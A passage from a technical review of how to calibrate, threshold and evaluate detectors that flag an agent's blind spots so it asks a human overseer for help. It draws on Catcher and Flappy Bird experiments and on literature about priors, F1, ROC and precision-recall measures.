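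In the running example, the true prior odds are 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, and the training prior odds are 1, so the correction divides the odds of each score by 19. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9/19, or about 0.47. The corrected probability is 0.47/1.47, or about 0.32. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.05, and only scores above 0.95 stay above 0.5.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proved the two-class formula. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new prior to its old one and rescales the results to add up to 1. Both formulas assume that the class proportions differ between training and use but the distribution of examples within each class does not.

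SMOTE breaks this assumption because its artificial examples lie between the real ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the formula on boosted trees trained with SMOTE on five datasets. Liu measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bins and averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. The error was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it.

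Plain copying can also be a problem in tree ensembles, because it may inflate the scores much less than the formula assumes. One of Liu's datasets had 70 common cases for every rare one. Averaged over a random forest and boosted trees, the calibration error was 0.008 on the original data and only 0.010 after copying the rare cases. If copying had multiplied all the odds by 70, the error would have been far larger. This is probably because deep trees keep splitting until each final group contains a single class, and copying the cases in such a group does not change its class proportions.

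Dividing the odds by 19 would then overcorrect. If a forest gives a score of 0.25 where the true probability is 0.20, the formula lowers the score to below 0.02. Whether the formula suits a particular forest depends on settings such as tree depth, so the agent needs to check it on held-out data.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Held-out data can also supply the correction itself. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns a score *f* into a probability:

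*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*Af* + *B*)).

The fitting procedure chooses *A* and *B* to make the held-out classes as probable as possible. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose six held-out observations, in order of increasing score, have the classes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the algorithm averages their classes and returns the probabilities 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

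Platt scaling's curve does not suit every classifier. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) proves that it cannot correctly calibrate a model that has learned its undersampled data perfectly. Using the score's log-odds as the input, instead of the raw score, fixes this. The correct curve then has a slope of 1 and, in the running example, an intercept of −log 19 (about −2.94), which is the prior correction again. The paper also proves that Platt scaling on the raw score can work when a model's scores are squeezed toward 0.5 in an S-shaped pattern.

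Random forests often give probabilities that are too close to the middle of the range. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, found this to some degree on five of their eight problems. A forest averages its trees' probabilities, so it can give a probability of 0 only if every tree does, and any noise in the trees pushes the average toward the middle.

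Platt scaling and isotonic regression both need positive cases. When Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases, Platt scaling did better below roughly 200 to 1,000 cases, and isotonic regression was at least as good with 1,000 or more. These counts include negatives, and blind spots are rarer than the positives in most of their problems. If the agent holds out 300 of the 1,000 observations, about 15 are blind spots, roughly the number of positives in 32 cases from a balanced problem.

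The labels make calibration harder. In the mismatch example, aggregation marks only about 10 of the 300 held-out observations as blind spots, and about three of those are false. With a budget of 250 direct labels, we would expect fewer than one held-out observation to be labeled 1. Isotonic regression is especially fragile here, because it assigns a probability of 1 to the highest-scoring observation whenever that observation is marked as a blind spot. Platt's method softens the targets to avoid such extremes. With 10 positives and 290 negatives, it fits the curve to 11/12 and 1/292 instead of 1 and 0.

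Neither method can correct errors in the classes it learns from. In the area with 250 observations, 20% are blind spots, but aggregation marks only 9.7% as blind spots. A perfect fit to the aggregated classes would therefore give an estimated risk of 9.7%.

Published results on clean labels are encouraging. Liu found that Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression to 0.025. F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 fell from 0.546 to 0.511 and 0.508, respectively, because more accurate probabilities put fewer rare cases above the cutoff. A low calibration error is also easy to achieve when positives are rare. In the running example, a model that gives every observation a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish positives from negatives.

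Recalibration could not always repair the damage from resampling in simulations by Carriero and colleagues, cited in the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026). *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a re-evaluation of published clinical models, advises against routine rebalancing when the goal is accurate probabilities. In 2001, Elkan had already recommended training on the data as they are, then making decisions from the probabilities and the costs.

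### Matching the flagged share to the prior

The last step of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method, which they call calibration, only sets the threshold. The forest scores the 30% of labelled observations held out from its final training. The program then tries each possible threshold *t* and chooses the one at which the share of these observations flagged matches the prior that Dawid–Skene estimated. With 300 held-out observations and an estimated prior of 5%, *t* falls between the 15th and 16th highest scores.

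The rule uses only the order of the scores, so dividing all the odds by 19 would change the value of *t* but not which observations are flagged. Choosing *t* does not turn the inflated scores into probabilities, and an agent that treated a score of 0.9 as a 90% risk would be as wrong as before.

The rule can fail when scores are tied. Suppose the forest gives all 250 observations in the risky area the same score and the other 750 a lower one. The program can then flag only 0%, 25% or 100% of the observations. Of these, 0% is closest to the prior of 5%, so the detector never asks for help. In practice the scores would vary a little, but the threshold would then separate observations by noise.

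When the estimated prior is right, precision equals recall. Let *P* be the number of blind spots, *F* the number of flagged observations and *T* the number of flagged observations that are blind spots. Then

precision = *T*/*F* and recall = *T*/*P*, so recall = precision × *F*/*P*.

If the flagged share *F* equals the true prior *P*, precision and recall are equal. If the estimated prior is half the true prior, *F* = *P*/2, so recall is half of precision and cannot exceed one half, however well the forest ranks the observations. The table applies this to the 1,000 observations in the running example, using some of the mistaken priors from earlier sections.

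| Estimated prior | Observations flagged | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (demonstrations that miss most blind spots) | 17 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2.5% (half the truth) | 25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5% (correct) | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 22.5% (false alarms with the safe row fixed) | 225 | 0.22 | 1 |

These limits assume that the threshold flags the same share of all observations as it does of the held-out ones. With only 300 held-out observations, a threshold meant to flag 5% could easily flag 4% or 6%. The limits also count every observation once, whereas the Catcher comparison of aggregation methods weighted observations by how often the agent visits them. Precision and recall can therefore differ in that comparison even with a correct prior.

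### A threshold based on costs

Matching the prior gives needless questions and missed blind spots roughly equal importance, even if one is far worse than the other. A threshold that accounts for the difference follows from the earlier rule for when a question is worthwhile. If a question carries a penalty *q* and an unacceptable action does harm *h*, the agent should ask when the probability of an unacceptable action exceeds *q*/*h*. If such an action is ten times as bad as a question, the threshold is 0.1.

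This is a special case of Elkan's general formula, in which each combination of decision and true class has a cost. A common mistake is to count the cost of a question only when it was needless, which gives a threshold of *q*/(*q* + *h*). A question takes up the overseer's time whether or not it was needed. Elkan criticises the cost table of a well-known credit dataset for a similar error. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

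The rule needs the probability of an error on this visit, but the classifier estimates the probability that the observation is a blind spot at all. The conversion is

probability of an error on this visit = probability of a blind spot × *r*,

where *r* is again the share of visits on which the agent's action is unacceptable, 20% in the mismatch example. The table gives the resulting risk for observations with different numbers of 1s among ten labels.

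| 1s among ten labels | Probability of a blind spot | Risk on this visit | Ask if an error is worse than about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 900 questions |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 150 questions |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 30 questions |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9 questions |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 6 questions |

If an error is as bad as 100 questions, the agent should ask about every observation with at least two labels of 1. It then flags about 118 observations and catches about 36 of the 50 blind spots. Precision is only 0.31, but the extra questions are worth asking when an error is so much worse than a question.

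Unlike prior matching, this calculation needs accurate probabilities. With *r* at 20%, an uncorrected score of 0.9 gives an estimated risk of 0.18, while the corrected score of 0.32 gives about 0.06. If an error is as bad as ten questions, the agent would ask if it used the uncorrected score but carry on if it used the corrected one.

Direct labels offer a simpler way to estimate the risk, because the share of 1s at an observation already estimates how often the agent's action is unacceptable there. The all-labels method learns this share from the features, so it would be a natural choice for estimating the risk of a visit, even though it did badly at identifying blind spots in Catcher. The labels must reflect the conditions in which the agent will act, so demonstrations by an overseer who avoids the hazard would make the risk look too low.

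Even an accurate risk for one visit may not capture the full value of asking a question. In Catcher, an answer may steer the paddle away from a bad fruit long before it gets close, so one question can prevent several later errors as well as the present one. The harm *h* would have to include those later errors.

### An imperfect demonstrator

The weakness of prior matching is clearest in an experiment with imperfect demonstrations. In Catcher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the usual optimal demonstrator with one that chose at random among all acceptable actions. They also varied the agent, using either its optimal simulator policy or one whose training they had stopped early. For each of the four combinations, they trained the detector on 50,000 mismatch labels. The agent then played with the detector, and the overseer supplied the best action whenever the detector flagged an observation.

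With the optimal demonstrator, the safe observations form the two clusters described earlier, one with only 0s and one with mixed labels. Dawid–Skene separated the observations with only 0s from all the others, so it put the mixed safe observations in the blind-spot group.

The random choices remove the clusters by adding mismatches everywhere. Suppose the agent's action is one of three acceptable actions in a safe observation. The imperfect demonstrator differs from it two thirds of the time, on either half of the screen. At a blind spot where the fruit is bad on half of the visits, the demonstrator still differs two thirds of the time when the fruit is good, but always differs when it is bad, because the agent's action is then unacceptable. About 83% of the labels at the blind spot are therefore 1s, compared with 67% at the safe observation.

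Telling these rates apart takes many labels. Ten labels would contain about eight 1s in one case and seven in the other, while a hundred would contain about 83 and 67. In the experiment, too, aggregation was less accurate with the imperfect demonstrator when the budget was small and more accurate when it was large.

The results with 50,000 labels were as follows. Aggregation accuracy is the share of observations that Dawid–Skene put in the right class.

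| Demonstrator | Agent's policy | Aggregation accuracy | F1, labelled | F1, new | Reward | Share of moves with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Imperfect | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Imperfect | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Imperfect | Imperfect | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

With an optimal agent, switching to the imperfect demonstrator lowered the reward from 44.9 to −9.7, even though it nearly doubled aggregation accuracy and raised both F1 scores. The detector's AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also rose from 0.6 to 0.96. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the first detector could barely rank the observations, while the second ranked them very well.

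The estimated prior caused this. With imperfect demonstrations, Dawid–Skene classified most observations correctly but estimated too few blind spots. The matching rule then set a very high threshold, and the agent asked roughly half as often. A larger label budget made this worse. Dawid–Skene's class assignments became more certain, and its estimate of the prior and the reward both fell. With optimal demonstrations, the detector wrongly flagged many safe observations, and the agent avoided danger because it asked so often.

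Ramakrishnan and colleagues checked this explanation by setting the threshold from the true prior for both kinds of demonstration. The detector trained on imperfect demonstrations then earned much more reward than the one trained on optimal demonstrations. This is convincing evidence that the threshold was at fault, though an agent outside a simulation would not know the true prior.

They also tried a practical substitute. The agent used 33% of its budget for optimal demonstrations, which served only to estimate the prior, and the other 67% for imperfect demonstrations, which supplied the labels for aggregation and training. The reward was much higher than with imperfect demonstrations alone. But the prior from the optimal demonstrations is useful because it is too high, as it includes many safe observations mislabeled as blind spots. Raising the estimated prior by hand might work as well,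 without needing people who can demonstrate perfectly at first and then less perfectly on request.

When an agent with an imperfect policy was paired with an optimal demonstrator, many of the agent's safe observations received only 1s, so Dawid–Skene could not recognise them as safe and estimated a high prior. The agent asked on 51% of its moves and earned the highest reward in the table. Part of that gain is unrelated to the detector, because a badly trained agent sometimes stays still or moves away when a bad fruit falls. This earns more than moving beneath the fruit, so the agent would do better than the optimal agent even without asking any questions.

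### Did relaxing the assumptions help?

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, relaxing the assumptions of an optimal overseer and an optimal simulator policy improved the models' performance. Both F1 scores are indeed higher in the other three rows of the table than in the first. Some of the gains are small, such as the rise from 0.258 to 0.295 on new observations with both assumptions relaxed, and the table gives no margins of error. Reward improved only with an optimal demonstrator and an imperfect agent. With both assumptions relaxed, it was less than half the original figure.

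Ramakrishnan and colleagues also write that relaxing both assumptions improved performance over relaxing either one alone. Only aggregation accuracy fits this claim, and it rose only from 0.929 with the imperfect demonstrator alone to 0.944 with both assumptions relaxed. Reward and F1 on labelled observations were each between the values obtained by relaxing one assumption at a time. F1 on new observations was lower than when either assumption was relaxed alone.

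Reward is also an incomplete measure because it doesn't account for how often an agent asks for help. The agent that earned 53.9 asked on about half its moves, while the one that earned 17.7 asked on one move in eleven. If each request carried a large enough penalty, the order could reverse. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold so that all the agents asked equally often.

### Other ways to estimate the prior

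A wrong prior can spoil a good ranking, so an estimate of the prior that does not come from Dawid–Skene would help. Saerens and colleagues proposed a way to get one from unlabelled examples. Their method starts from the training prior and applies EM, alternately correcting every score with the current prior and averaging the corrected probabilities to get the new prior.

Suppose the balanced classifier, which assumes a prior of 50%, gives a score of 0.83 to the 250 observations in the risky area and 0 to the other 750. The average score is 0.83 × 250/1,000, or about 21%, which becomes the new estimate of the prior. Correcting for this prior lowers the scores in the risky area to about 0.55 and the average to about 14%. The next estimate is about 11%, and further repetitions converge to the correct value of 5%.

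With an imperfect classifier, the estimate of the prior is less exact. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 artificial examples of each class and applied it to test sets with different proportions. The average estimate was 14.7% when the true prior was 10%, and 21.4% when it was 20%. If the agent used 14.7% to set its threshold, precision could not exceed 0.68. Using the estimate still raised the network's accuracy on the 10% test sets from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true prior.

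A blind-spot agent could apply the method to everything it observes, including places the demonstrator never visited. But the blind spots in the training data would have to resemble those the agent meets, and in Catcher the demonstrator stays far from bad fruit. Because the classifier learned from the aggregated classes, the method would also carry over any errors in them.

In their 2019 work on a human and an agent with different blind spots, Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined two datasets with different biases. The simulator data contained many states where the human would fail but none where the agent would. The demonstrations were few but included states where the agent would fail. Pooling the two would make agent blind spots seem far too rare because there was more simulator data.

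Let α*ₐ* be the share of real-world states that are agent blind spots, α*ₕ* the share that are human blind spots and α*ₙ* the share where both can act safely. Let *H* be the share of simulator states labelled as human blind spots, and *D* the share of demonstrated states labelled as agent blind spots. The equations are

*H* = α*ₕ* / (α*ₕ* + α*ₙ*)

*D* = α*ₐ* / (α*ₐ* + α*ₙ*)

α*ₐ* + α*ₕ* + α*ₙ* = 1.

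Suppose 3,000 of 15,000 simulator states are human blind spots and 50 of 500 demonstrated states are agent blind spots. Then *H* = 0.20 and *D* = 0.10. The first equation gives α*ₕ* = 0.25α*ₙ*, and the second gives α*ₐ* ≈ 0.11α*ₙ*. Substituting both into the third gives 1.36α*ₙ* = 1, so α*ₙ* ≈ 0.735, α*ₕ* ≈ 0.184 and α*ₐ* ≈ 0.082. In the pooled data, agent blind spots would make up only 50 of 15,500 states, or 0.3%.

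The researchers then resampled the data to match these shares and trained one classifier for each partner. This avoids the inflated risk estimates that come from training at 50%. It also removes the need for a threshold, because the hand-off rule compares the two partners' estimated risks directly. The priors still affect who gets control, since raising a partner's prior raises that partner's estimated risk. The experiments tested the method without feature selection but not without the estimated priors, so the priors' contribution is unknown.

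The equations assume that there are no shared blind spots and that each dataset contains blind spots and safe states in realistic proportions. If the demonstrations came from roads with so many ambulances that *D* was 0.20 instead of 0.10, the estimate of α*ₐ* would rise from 8.2% to 16.7%. In the original problem, where the overseer has no blind spots, *H* is 0 and the equations reduce to α*ₐ* = *D*. The estimate is then the share of blind spots among the demonstrated states, which is too low whenever the demonstrator avoids the hazard.

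## Measuring how well a detector finds rare blind spots

A detector's precision depends on how common blind spots are in the place where it is tested. Let α be the prior, also called the base rate, *R* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe observations that the detector flags. Flagged blind spots then make up α*R* of all observations and flagged safe ones make up (1 − α)*f*, so

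precision = α*R* / (α*R* + (1 − α)*f*).

With a recall of 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a base rate of 1%, a detector's precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15. Among 10,000 observations, it finds 90 of the 100 blind spots and also flags 495 safe observations. Its precision rises to 0.49 at a base rate of 5% and to 0.95 at 50%.

The odds version shows what it would take to do better:

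odds that a flagged observation is a blind spot = prior odds × *R*/*f*.

If 1% of observations are blind spots, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the ratio of recall to false positive rate, *R*/*f*, must be 99 for half of the flags to be right. A detector with a recall of 0.9 could then flag at most 0.9% of safe observations.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical contest in which the base rate had this effect. Eleven teams built detectors for early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. The hidden test set had 3,232 images with such changes and 23,176 without. With its threshold set to find 90% of the lesions, the winning detector had a precision of 0.32. The organisers then resampled the images to one lesion per 100 normal images, which is closer to routine check-ups, and the median precision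 fell to 0.035, so only about one in 29 flagged images would show a real lesion. Both precision figures imply that the detector flagged roughly a quarter of the normal images.

### What F1 rewards

F1 is easier to interpret when written in counts. If a detector flags *T* blind spots, misses *M* and wrongly flags *W* safe observations, then

F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + *M* + *W*).

A miss therefore counts exactly as much as a false alarm. F-beta changes the exchange rate:

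F-beta = (1 + β²)*T* / ((1 + β²)*T* + β²*M* + *W*).

In the F2 score (β = 2), one miss counts as much as four false alarms. Suppose there are 50 blind spots. One detector flags 60 observations and catches 40 of them, and another flags 100 and catches 48. The first has the higher F1 (0.73 against 0.64), but the second has the higher F2 (0.80 against 0.77). If a missed ambulance were as bad as 100 false alarms, β would have to be 10.

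Statisticians have harsher objections to F1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) checked 32 measures against two requirements. First, a model that gives the true probabilities should get the best expected score. Second, the measure should either leave out the consequences of errors or weigh them properly. F1 was the only measure to fail both. In the paper's example, a model estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, and doctors would act on any risk above 10%. Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate, but F1 at that threshold got worse.

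Rare events add another difficulty. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, shows that the threshold with the highest F1 drifts towards 0 or 1 as events become rarer, even if the model stays the same. The proposed replacement is

recall / (α′*f* + 1 − α′),

where α′ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the user minds false alarms. The base rate does not appear in it, so the best threshold stays put. Nikolopoulos justifies this by assuming that a missed event does more harm the rarer such events are, roughly in proportion to 1/α. That may suit bank failures, but blocking an ambulance is no worse in a town with few ambulances. With fixed harms, the threshold ought to move with the base rate.

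### Weighting by visits

An ordinary F1 score counts every observation once, whether the agent meets it daily or never. The visit weights that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used to compare aggregation methods correct for this. If *v*(*o*) is the number of times the agent visits an observation, then

weighted recall = total *v*(*o*) over flagged blind spots / total *v*(*o*) over all blind spots,

and weighted precision replaces the denominator with the total over all flagged observations. Suppose a detector finds 40 of 50 blind spots, but the ten it misses account for half of the agent's visits to blind spots. Its recall is 0.80 without weights and 0.50 with them.

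The papers mention the weights only for that comparison, not for the table of F1 scores by feedback type, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

Visits are an imperfect measure of importance. They come from an agent acting alone, and an agent that asks for help ends up in different places. They also don't reflect how often the hazard is present. If recall is weighted by *v*(*o*)*r*(*o*) instead of *v*(*o*), where *r*(*o*) is the share of visits on which the agent's action is unacceptable, it gives the share of unacceptable actions that the detector would have caught. This is closer to what an operator wants to know and is easy to compute in a simulated game.

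### ROC and precision–recall curves

Precision and recall describe a detector at one threshold, while a curve shows how it performs across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and the AUC used in earlier sections is the area under it. The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall. Its area is usually estimated by average precision, which is calculated by ranking the observations by score, computing the precision at the rank of each blind spot, and taking the mean.

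The ROC curve is the same at every base rate, because each axis is calculated from only one class. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that this can mislead readers. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive cases with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. At one point on the ROC curve, which was the same in both settings, a classifier found 500 positives. It raised 160 false alarms in the first setting and 1,600 in the second, so about three quarters of its flags were right in the first and about one quarter in the second.

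They also compared five programs that search a worm's genome for a certain kind of gene. Of the 13,555 candidates, 111 were real. The program with the highest ROC area (0.886) had a precision–recall area of 0.054. Another had a lower ROC area (0.772) but nearly twice the precision–recall area (0.106). A random ranking would have had a precision–recall area of about 0.008.

A good ranking can have a low precision–recall area when positives are rare. In an example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354 when the share of positives dropped from 50% to 1%, while the ROC area stayed at 0.866. The lower average precision was still 32 times the expected score of a random ranking. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a similar example in which precision fell from 94.4% to 47.2% with no change in ROC area.

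### Is the precision–recall area better for rare classes?

Many researchers have concluded that it is. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They proved that the two areas differ mainly in which mistakes they penalise. Let *t* be the score of a randomly chosen positive case, *f*(*t*) the false-alarm rate at that threshold and *g*(*t*) the share of all cases above it. Then

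ROC area = 1 − average of *f*(*t*)

precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − α) × average of *f*(*t*)/*g*(*t*).

Few cases have very high scores, so *g*(*t*) is small at the top of the ranking, and dividing by it gives false alarms there more weight.

Suppose a detector ranks 20 observations, and the only two blind spots are in second and tenth place. The ROC area is 0.75 and the average precision is 0.35. Swapping the first two observations raises the ROC area to 0.78 and the average precision to 0.60. Swapping the ninth and tenth instead also raises the ROC area to 0.78, but it raises the average precision only to 0.36.

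McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the metric by the model's purpose. If misses are very harmful, the threshold will be low, and the mistakes worth fixing are among the low scores. The ROC area gives those mistakes full weight. If false alarms must be kept to a minimum, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs, the top of the ranking matters most and the precision–recall area is the better guide. By this argument, the ROC area suits an agent that might block an ambulance, and the precision–recall area suits an agent whose overseer can answer only a handful of questions.

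The precision–recall area can also favour some groups over others. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Repeatedly choosing the ranking with the best precision–recall area improved the ranking within the first group but worsened it within the second, while choosing by ROC area improved both. Tests on real data gave mixed results where the groups had similar positive rates and showed a clearer effect where the rates were further apart. A blind-spot detector chosen by precision–recall area could do worse at finding blind spots in a district where they are rare.

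McDermott and colleagues disagree with Saito and Rehmsmeier less than their papers' titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mostly discuss what someone about to use a classifier on imbalanced data can learn from a plot, and McDermott and colleagues accept that the precision–recall curve can be informative for that. They dispute the general rule that the area under this curve is the better way to compare models when one class is rare. They found the rule in 424 papers, of which 167 cited nothing for it and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

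Later authors have not settled on one measure. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the ROC area, arguing that the precision–recall area mixes the quality of a ranking with its usefulness and measures neither clearly. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a method for imbalanced data, still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier as showing that the precision–recall area is more informative. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for users who must limit the share of false alarms among their flags, and instead measures the highest recall possible within that limit. Jaspers and colleagues ranked their contestants by precision at 90% recall, though a different team had the best precision–recall area on the resampled test sets. Van Calster and colleagues also object to fixed recall targets, because reaching 90% recall can require very different thresholds depending on the base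 rate.

For blind spots, the ROC area is a reasonable way to compare rankings, especially between tests with different base rates, but it can't predict how many questions an overseer will face. The winner of the medical contest had a ROC area of 0.92 on the full test set and would still have overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

### Twenty blind spots are not many

Suppose a test set contains 20 blind spots and the detector finds 18. The measured recall is 0.90, but chance plays a large part in a sample this small. The textbook formula for a 95% interval gives 0.77 to 1.03, which is impossible at the upper end. Wilson's interval avoids this. For a measured share *p* among *n* cases, it is

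[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If a detector finds 18 out of 20 blind spots, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its recall runs from 0.70 to 0.97. If it finds 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 0.85 and 0.93, but at a base rate of 1% a random sample needs about 20,000 observations to include 200 blind spots.

Finding no unacceptable actions is also weak evidence that none occur. By the rule of three described earlier, 300 independent visits without one show only that the rate is probably below about 1%. The same limit applies to checks of unflagged observations. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 observations, and 800 of those are blind spots. If someone checks 300 of the 99,000 unflagged observations at random and finds no blind spots, up to about 1% of the unflagged ones, or 990, could still be blind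 spots. Recall might then be as low as 800/1,790, or about 0.45.

The bootstrap, which resamples the test set, gives intervals for measures such as F1 that have no simple interval formula. Jaspers and colleagues drew 1,000 versions of their test set, each with all the normal images and about 230 lesion images. The winning team came first in only 60% of them. In Catcher, a bootstrap should draw whole games instead of single observations, because one falling fruit produces many related labels.

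Ramakrishnan and colleagues report standard errors over 25 runs in their comparison of aggregation methods. These measure how much the result varies when the experiment is repeated in the same game. They don't measure how well the method would work with other hazards, and the evidence on that comes from only two games.

### When the test labels are wrong

Outside a simulator, the test labels would also come from an overseer, and a blind spot whose hazard never appeared during testing would be labeled safe. If the detector flagged it, the test would count that correct warning as a false alarm.

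With direct labels and an overseer who never errs, the size of this error is easy to work out. Let *c* be the chance that a blind spot gets at least one 1. With *n* independent labels, *c* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. If the detector is equally likely to flag blind spots that got a 1 and those that did not, then

true recall = measured recall

true precision = measured precision / *c*

true base rate = measured base rate / *c*.

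The detector flags 60 observations, of which 40 are blind spots. If a hazard appears on 20% of visits and each observation has three labels, *c* is 0.49, so the test confirms only about 20 of the 40. Measured precision is then 0.33, while true precision is 0.67. With ten labels per observation, *c* rises to 0.89 and measured precision to 0.60.

The ROC area suffers much less. If a share *u* of the apparently safe observations are really blind spots, then

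measured area = (1 − *u*) × true area + *u*/2,

because a blind spot is as likely as not to outscore another blind spot. With three labels, *u* is about 2.6%, and a true area of 0.95 would appear as 0.94. Solving the equation for the true area gives the correction.

These corrections fail when the detector finds frequent hazards more easily than rare ones, which is likely if it learned from the same kind of labels. In the earlier example with 25 frequent hazards and 25 rare ones, ten labels per observation revealed only about 29 of the 50 blind spots, nearly all of them frequent. If the detector flags 24 of the frequent hazards and 5 of the rare ones, its true recall is 0.58, but its measured recall is 0.84. More labels per observation would slowly reveal the remaining blind spots, but no formula can account for them unless we know how rare they are.

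Mismatch labels produce errors in both directions. If the testers know both error rates, they can recover the true precision by applying the earlier correction for a share of positives to the flagged observations. This again assumes that the label errors are independent of what the detector flags. A detector that learned to flag harmless mismatches would be wrong about the same observations as the test labels. Fresh labels on the agent's own actions are therefore a much better test than more demonstrations, even if there are fewer fresh labels.

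### Choosing which observations to check

Random sampling wastes most labels on obviously safe observations, but the detector's scores can help choose a better sample. Suppose 100 of 10,000 observations are blind spots. The detector flags 500 observations, including 80 of the blind spots, and the overseer has time to settle the true class of 1,000 observations. A random sample of that size would contain only about ten blind spots. If the detector had flagged eight of those ten, the interval for its recall would run from 0.49 to 0.94.

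Stratified sampling divides the observations into groups and samples each at its own rate. The overseer could check all 500 flagged observations and a random 500 of the 9,500 others. Checking every flagged observation gives the exact precision, 80/500, or 0.16. Each blind spot found among the unflagged observations counts as 19, because the overseer checked one in 19 of them. Finding one gives an estimated recall of 80/99, or 0.81, and finding two gives 0.68. The chance of finding none, which would give an estimate of 1, is about 35%. Recall remains uncertain because so few of the missed blind spots enter the sample.

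Dividing the unflagged group again by score helps if most of the missed blind spots score just below the threshold. Importance sampling takes this further by giving every observation its own probability of selection. If the overseer makes *m* independent draws, and *q*ᵢ is the probability of choosing observation *i* on each draw, then

estimated number of blind spots = sum of *y*ᵢ / (*m* *q*ᵢ) over the draws,

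where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a blind spot and 0 otherwise. Likely blind spots come up often and count for little each time. The estimate is right on average only if every possible blind spot has some chance of selection. Leaving out the lowest scores would remove exactly the blind spots that the detector knows least about, and recall would look better than it is. But a very small *q*ᵢ is also a problem, because a single surprise can then swing the whole estimate.

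Newer adaptive designs update the probabilities as labels come in. For blind spots, all of these designs work best with recordings, such as footage from cameras that capture more than the agent perceives, because evaluators on a live road cannot make an ambulance appear when the agent makes a chosen observation.

### Detection scores and rewards

A blind-spot detector is meant to prevent serious errors without asking too many questions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore compared agents that asked the simulated overseer when an observation was flagged with one that never asked and one that always did. The results in Flappy Bird were as follows.

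| Agent | Reward, strict overseer | Moves with a question | Reward, lenient overseer | Moves with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |
| Demonstrations scored by mismatch | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
| Demonstrations with review | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |

With corrections from the lenient overseer, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on only 14% of moves. This is a good result for the method, though the agent still lost far more than it earned. With mismatch demonstrations, it closed 39% of the gap and asked more often.

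The agent whose detector was trained on reviewed demonstrations did worse than an agent that never asked. The overseer's demonstrations began with the bird flying low towards the pipes, and the review had marked the agent's different actions in those first states as acceptable. The agent therefore didn't ask there, flew high and collected large penalties. This explains why the detector was of little help, but not why it did harm. Perhaps the occasional answer kept the bird in the air longer, giving it more chances to lose points. The table has no margins of error, so part of the difference could be chance.

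Neither paper includes an agent that asks questions at random moments. If such an agent closed nearly as much of the gap by asking on 14% of moves, little of the improvement would be due to the detector.

### A poor F1 score with a good reward

In Catcher with the lenient overseer, training on mismatch demonstrations gave an F1 score of 0.209 on labelled observations, compared with 0.636 for training on corrections. The agent trained on mismatch demonstrations still earned more reward, but it also asked for help more often.

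The detector had learned to flag the harmless mismatches far from bad fruit, which lowers its precision. But when the agent asks the overseer for help there, the overseer tells it to move away, so the paddle never gets near the fruit. As a result, the detector hardly needs to recognize the blind spots close to the fruit, which it has learned little about.

After review, the detector no longer flags these distant observations, so the agent walks towards the fruit without asking and reaches positions that the demonstrations hardly cover. Corrections also have a gap in labels close to bad fruit, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the lower reward of corrections to this gap.

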